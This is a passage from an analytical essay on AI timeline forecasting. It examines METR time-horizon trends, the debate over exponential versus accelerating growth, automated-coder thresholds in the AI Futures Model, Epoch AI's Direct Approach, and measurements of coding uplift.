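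titotal's other main objection was that the data can't establish the shape. He fitted the accelerating curve to METR's 11 data points, letting the data choose α, and then fitted a curve whose exponent contains the square of time. Both have three free parameters, and the difference in fit was negligible. By 2030, the first has an infinite horizon and the second has one of a few months. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the past, and said that their case for acceleration was mainly conceptual.

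They argue that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth can't reach in a finite time. They also think that long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. If so, an AI needs to learn less to go from one-year to two-year tasks than to go from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

titotal doubts both points. AI has far more examples of short tasks to learn from than of long ones, which could make the later doublings harder. He also finds an infinite horizon implausible, and points out that the original forecast did not fully endorse that argument. Kwa and colleagues do accept that a future AI could technically have an infinite horizon. Even so, the argument implies only that growth must speed up at some point. It can't show that growth was already speeding up when horizons were measured in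 minutes, which is what a forecast for the next few years needs.

titotal also extended the model backwards and found that it fitted METR's earlier data badly. The forecasters traced much of the poor fit to a programming error, and after they fixed it the accelerating version fitted much better. They hadn't checked this fit before publishing, so they had not tuned the curve to produce it. The improved fit still isn't a clean test, because they had seen METR's chart when they chose the parameter values. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic moved one forecaster's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecasters nevertheless concluded that they should have given acceleration more weight.

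Their later model keeps the same idea but expresses it as a growth factor, which compares the difficulty of each doubling with the one before. The model measures difficulty by how much more computing power a doubling needs, after allowing for better algorithms. A factor of 1 means that every doubling is equally hard, and a factor below 1 means that doublings get easier. According to METR, changing this factor can move the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The forecasters' median is 0.92. When one reader set it to 1, the model didn't predict an automated coder until 2042.

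A simplified version that uses dates instead of computing power shows that the past data do carry some information about this factor. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 3.5 to 719 minutes, or 7.7 doublings in 1,059 days. If each doubling took 8% less time than the one before, the first took 179 days and the next will take 94. This curve gives 85 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a measured horizon of 60 minutes. A constant doubling time between the same endpoints gives 126 minutes, so the accelerating curve is closer.

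But a line that bends in 2024 can match all three measurements, and ends with a similar doubling time of about 97 days. The data favour some kind of speed-up over a constant pace since 2023. They don't show whether the speed-up was a single step or will continue. The forecast depends heavily on the growth factor because it determines what happens next.

### Beyond the longest tasks

Reaching a one-month horizon (167 hours) would not settle the question either. If doublings keep taking 94 days, the horizon will reach that length about 51 weeks after Opus 4.6. If each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, it will get there about five weeks sooner. By then, the two projections will differ by a factor of only 1.3, while METR's margin of error for a single system has usually been about a factor of 2 in each direction.

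Measuring much longer horizons would distinguish between the curves, but METR's tasks are too short. None takes a human more than 30 hours, and METR calls horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Locating the point where success falls to 50% requires tasks on both sides of it. When a system passes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the success curve.

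METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours. For the end of that month, 400 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the old slope predicted a horizon of 3.8 hours and the 89-day slope predicted 22.5 hours. The result is further evidence against the old slope, but it establishes little else, because it is compatible with steady growth since 2024, with continuing acceleration, and with a doubling time somewhat longer than 89 days.

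There are so few long tasks that a handful can change a system's horizon a great deal. Excluding the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 431 minutes, almost entirely because it removed a few machine-learning research problems on which the model did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these problems, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. Opus 4.6 may be especially good at that type of problem, which would make its horizon a poor guide to its performance on other work of the same length.

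Longer tasks would help, but it isn't obvious what they should be. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects involve other people. As the note by one of the METR paper's main authors points out, a three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone on a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it can do the whole project alone. None of METR's tasks involve going back and forth with a person, so extending the current trend to three years can't show which of these the AI could do.

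## Checking a capability threshold

A trend in time horizons gives a date for a milestone only once someone says what horizon the milestone requires. If growth is exponential,

time left = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present level)

Suppose the milestone is fully automated coding, the horizon is now 16 hours and doubles every four months, and a year of full-time work is 2,000 hours.

| Threshold | Multiple of the present horizon | Doublings needed | Time left |
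| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 work-year | 125 | 7.0 | 28 months |
| 3 work-years | 375 | 8.6 | 34 months |
| 125 work-years | 15,625 | 13.9 | 56 months |

Sixteen hours is METR's lower bound on Claude Mythos Preview's horizon, so the waits may be shorter. If that horizon were 32 hours, each wait would be four months shorter.

The threshold and the present level must also refer to the same success rate. METR's 16-hour horizon is for 50% success. If the milestone requires 80% success, and the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in the earlier example curve, the one-year threshold is 37 months away instead of 28.

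At this pace, going from a one-year horizon to a 125-year horizon takes 28 months. If the doubling time went back to 207 days, the same increase would take nearly four years. A mistake about the threshold therefore shifts the forecast date more when growth is slow.

The measurements behind the trend can't show which threshold is right. METR would have recorded the same horizons whether automated coding requires a one-year horizon or a 125-year one, so the likelihood ratio between the two thresholds is 1. More measurements of the same kind would improve the estimate of the doubling time but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the threshold.

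### The automated-coder threshold

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier forecasting models with the AI Futures Model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the model's main milestone on the way to superintelligence is an *automated coder*, an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. To qualify, an AI placed in a present-day company would have to get as much coding done without human coders as the company's human coders would without any AI, while using at most 5% of the company's computing power.

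The model measures progress in *effective compute*, which is the training compute a developer would need to match a system's performance using a fixed set of training methods. It converts METR's trend into a relation between time horizon and effective compute, then extends that relation to the threshold horizon to find the effective compute an automated coder requires. It uses projections of computing power, staff and software progress to calculate when a company will have that much.

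The model also assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows. An automated coder can do all of them, so the threshold fixes one point on the curve. An estimate of present *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI already speeds up coding, fixes another. Between these two points, the curve determines how much AI accelerates its own development.

An estimate of present uplift can't check the threshold when it is used this way. An S-curve with a fixed ceiling has two free parameters, so such a curve can pass through both points wherever the threshold is. A higher threshold only makes the curve less steep. This is an instance of the case Schurz describes, in which a framework could have been fitted to any outcome.

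The forecasters call the threshold a guess and say that only some of the model's parameters rest on data. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough for automated coding, or whether it would take a 100-year horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach 100 years 41 months after it reaches one month.

He also suspected that the threshold depends on the shape of the trend. His preferred version of the model, which has accelerating growth, put the automated coder in 2029. With exponential growth and everything else unchanged, the date moved to 2034, or to 2030 if he used the faster doubling time of recent years. But he wasn't sure he should leave everything else unchanged, because someone who expects exponential growth may interpret long horizons differently and choose a different threshold. A forecaster who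 changes only the trend or only the threshold may be testing a combination that nobody believes.

### Three years becomes one

A few months later, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because Opus 4.6 and other new systems had continued the fast trend. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

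Dividing the threshold by three removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace. It removes less time in a model where later doublings go faster.

Opus 4.6 justified the cut if it did more useful work than Kokotajlo had expected from a system with its horizon, because a given horizon would then correspond to more useful work than he had thought. If it was impressive because its horizon was so long, that is evidence about the trend, which he had already taken into account by shortening the doubling time. Lowering the threshold for the same reason would count that evidence twice. The published reason is consistent with either explanation, and readers can't tell why the right factor was three rather than two or ten.

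The group's December model put full coding automation roughly three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The forecasters said that improvements to their modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had.

They broke down a five-year delay using the parameter values of Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters. About two years came from assuming that AI speeds up AI research less before coding is fully automated. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added a year, and accounting for the computing power that experiments need added another. Revised parameter values added the last year, including 0.6 years from 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected. New horizon measurements therefore account for about an eighth of the delay.

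Correcting a model is a good reason to change a forecast. But if a date moves five years mostly because of corrections, it was less certain than the fit to the data made it look. Lifland adjusts for this uncertainty by hand. The December model gave him a median of late 2030, and he moved it to mid-2032, mainly because of mistakes he might not have found and possible shortages of training data. In effect, he was giving some probability to the catch-all.

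### A year of what kind of work?

A one-year horizon means little unless the forecaster says which tasks it covers. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates horizons for software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He thought that by 1 March 2026 the best publicly available systems could do such tasks half the time even if they would take a human somewhere between a month and several years. That is roughly 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. He thought the horizon on tasks picked at random inside AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's.

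These two kinds of work differ by a factor of 40 to 60, a gap that would take about two years to close at four months per doubling. The figures are one person's judgement, based partly on a few large projects that he gave to AI systems. But the gap has a plausible explanation. When a task is easy to check, an AI can write its own tests and keep revising until it passes them, so a bad decision along the way rarely makes it fail.

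If he is right, AI may already have passed a one-year horizon on easily checked tasks without becoming an automated coder. This doesn't surprise him, because most research at AI companies needs expensive experiments or good judgement about which ideas to try.

METR advises reading its two-hour tasks as tasks that a new employee or freelancer with little background could do in two hours. This reading is hard to extend to year-long tasks, because someone who has spent six months on a project is no longer new to it.

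The note by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors gives a more basic reason for doubting any simple conversion from horizon to automation. An AI with twice the horizon might need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix. Some work is also worth giving to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR would need about 300 very different tasks of each length to measure a 99% horizon.

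### What non-arrival shows

Some evidence about a threshold comes from levels that AI has already passed without reaching the milestone. The research organisation Epoch AI used such evidence in a 2023 forecast based on its Direct Approach. The milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and the threshold was an amount of training compute.

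The argument starts from a task, such as writing a scientific paper that a human judge can't tell from an expert's. If the floor of a language model's scaling law is the unpredictability of human writing, then the loss above that floor is the average amount of evidence per token, for an ideal judge, that a machine wrote the text. Halving this excess loss doubles the number of tokens the judge must read. With enough compute, the judge would need more tokens than the paper contains.

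The model has a "slowdown" parameter for how much slower human judges are than ideal ones. Epoch AI had no reliable data on this, so it polled its own staff and got a distribution with a median of 53.1, with 15% of the probability below 9.84 and 15% above 290. Those two values differ by a factor of 29, but loss falls so slowly with compute that going from the lower value to the higher one cuts the required compute by a factor of nearly four billion. This calculation uses Epoch AI's central exponents and assumes the best balance of model size and data. The training runs behind the scaling law can't reduce this uncertainty, because they involve no human judges.

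Epoch AI then adjusted the threshold because training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOPs had not produced transformative AI. To see what such an adjustment can do in a simpler case, suppose one framework spreads its probability for the threshold evenly over the orders of magnitude from 10²⁴ to 10³⁴ FLOPs, and another spreads it evenly from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸. Training runs reach 10²⁶ and the milestone hasn't arrived. The wide framework gave this outcome a probability of 0.8, because eight of its ten orders of magnitude lie above 10²⁶. The narrow one gave it 0.5, because two of its four do. The outcome therefore favours the wide framework by 1.6 to 1.

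If the frameworks started out equally probable, the probability of the wide one rises to 62%. The chance that the milestone arrives within the next factor of ten in compute also rises, from 17.5% before any of the runs to 27%, even though the shift toward the wide framework might seem to favor a later date. This happens because each framework now spreads its probability over fewer levels.

In this example, passing a level rules it out completely. Epoch AI's adjustment is gentler. It treats arrival as a chance event that becomes more frequent as compute grows, and the threshold T is the level at which the expected rate is one arrival a year:

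P(no arrival) = e^(−Σ years × (compute/T)^0.3)

The sum covers eight years with training runs of 10¹⁷ FLOPs, two at 10²³ and one at 10²⁵. The probability that the capability has not arrived is then 22% if the threshold T is 10²⁵, 68% if it is 10²⁷, and 98% if it is 10³¹. The evidence favours 10³¹ over 10²⁵ by 4.5 to 1, but over 10²⁷ by only 1.4 to 1. Non-arrival is useful evidence against thresholds near or below the amounts of compute people have tried, but it hardly distinguishes between thresholds far above them.

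The fact that existing models had not transformed the economy can also enter the calculation twice. If the staff who answered the poll chose their numbers knowing this, the slowdown parameter already included part of the adjustment.

Epoch AI also made a change in the opposite direction. It regards the Direct Approach's threshold as close to an upper limit, because developers may find a method that needs less compute than imitating human writing. So it reduced each threshold's distance from 10²⁵, measured in orders of magnitude, to five sevenths of the original, and a threshold of 10³² became 10³⁰. The final forecast had a median of 2029 and a 10% chance of a date after 2084.

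The same reasoning applies to time horizons, but the evidence accumulates slowly. There are about 14 doublings between 16 hours and 125 work-years. If a forecaster spreads the probability of where the automated-coder threshold lies evenly over them, each doubling that passes without an automated coder removes only 7% of the original probability.

### Measuring uplift directly

A threshold would have better support if a separate measurement of AI's usefulness implied the same value. In August 2026, the AI Futures forecasters began using coding uplift as such a measurement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it is unclear which finite time horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to forecast from uplift.

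Their simplest version applies the threshold formula to uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The time left is 5 × log₂(19/1), or 21 months. The full AI Futures Model uses a threshold of 32, which adds less than four months. Raising the horizon threshold from one year to 125 years added 28 months, so the choice of threshold matters much less when capability is measured by uplift.

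The uncertainty hasn't gone away, though. Much of it has moved to the present level.

| Present uplift | Time until uplift reaches 20 | Time until uplift reaches 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.04 | 44 months | 48 months |
| 2 | 21 months | 25 months |
| 4 | 13 months | 17 months |

All three present values come from the August update. The lowest is Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, which he takes from a METR experiment. The highest is the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's employees.

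A METR trial with data from February to June 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down by 20%. METR began another trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. But METR (2026) reported in February that many developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who expected the most help from AI were probably the most likely to decline, so the results probably understate the speed-up, and METR considers them unreliable.

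Other methods err in the opposite direction. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 records of seven METR employees working with a coding agent in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Dividing this estimate by the time people spent gave time savings factors of about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as soft upper bounds and thinks the real productivity gain is substantially lower. One possible reason is that people give an agent tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

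Self-reports are easy to collect, but the results depend on what the survey asks. Clawdbytes' *Measuring the self-reported impact of early 2026 AI on tech worker productivity* (2026) summarises a METR survey in which the median technical worker said that AI made their work three times as fast. In the same survey, the median reported increase in the *value* of that work was only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected a gap, because people use AI most for the tasks that are easiest to automate, and these tend to be worth less.

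In July, METR (2026) tried to work out uplift from the amount of code people write. Contributors at Anthropic were producing eight times as much as before. If M is this increase, g is the speed-up in coding and U is the speed-up in research as a whole, then

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

where σ describes how easily researchers can replace other work with coding. Suppose they used to spend half their time on coding. If σ is 1, research is 2.8 times as fast. If it is 0.5 or 2, the figure is still 2.7 or 2.9, so uncertainty about σ hardly matters for research uplift.

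But it matters a lot for coding uplift, which the automated-coder threshold refers to. The same eightfold increase implies that coding is 23 times as fast if σ is 0.5, 8 times if it is 1, and 4.8 times if it is 2. An uplift of 23 is already above Kokotajlo's threshold of 20. Nobody claims that an automated coder has arrived, so either σ isn't as low as 0.5, the extra code is worth less than the old, or the threshold is too low, and we can't tell which from the amount of code alone.

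#### From uplift to a horizon threshold

To test a horizon threshold, a forecaster needs uplift at two or more different horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a rule for converting uplift into automation. If AI does a share f of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest as before, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f). An uplift of 1.6 therefore implies that f is 37.5%. In this model, as in the AI Futures Model, f is assumed to follow an S-curve.

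Suppose that uplift was 1.6 at the start of 2026, when the best measured horizon was 320 minutes, and that horizons grow eightfold every year. If uplift was 1.25 a year earlier, the extended curve reaches 95% automation at a horizon of about 10 work-years, but if it was 1.4, the curve doesn't reach 95% until more than 130,000 work-years. This small difference in the earlier uplift changes the implied threshold by a factor of over 10,000, and no study from early 2025 was precise enough to distinguish the two values. The METR trial from that period found a slowdown, which the formula can't produce from any positive share of automation.

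The simpler model avoids horizons. It has eight parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032. But it still depends on an assumption about how quickly capability turns into automation. It assumes that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times the starting effective compute. On the same S-curve, going from 50% to 99% takes between about 1,000 and 240 million times the starting amount. At the growth rates the model assumes for January 2026, that increase would take less than three years at the low end and more than seven at the high end.

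METR describes these ranges as educated guesses. It doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025. Repeated uplift studies would narrow the ranges.

#### Do the methods agree?

The August update also extrapolates from revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extend this relation and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder.

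Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from horizons, uplift and revenue, which struck him and made him somewhat more confident. But the methods weren't fully independent. The same person guessed the parameters for all three, and each sets the same quantity in the same model, so they share its projections of computing power and staff. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results before choosing values, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's output when he set his uplift parameters.

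Future uplift measurements would be a cleaner test. Kokotajlo's medians imply a rise from an uplift of 2 in August 2026 to about 3 by January 2027 and 5 by June. Researchers could check these figures long before uplift gets near 20, if they can find enough developers willing to work without AI.
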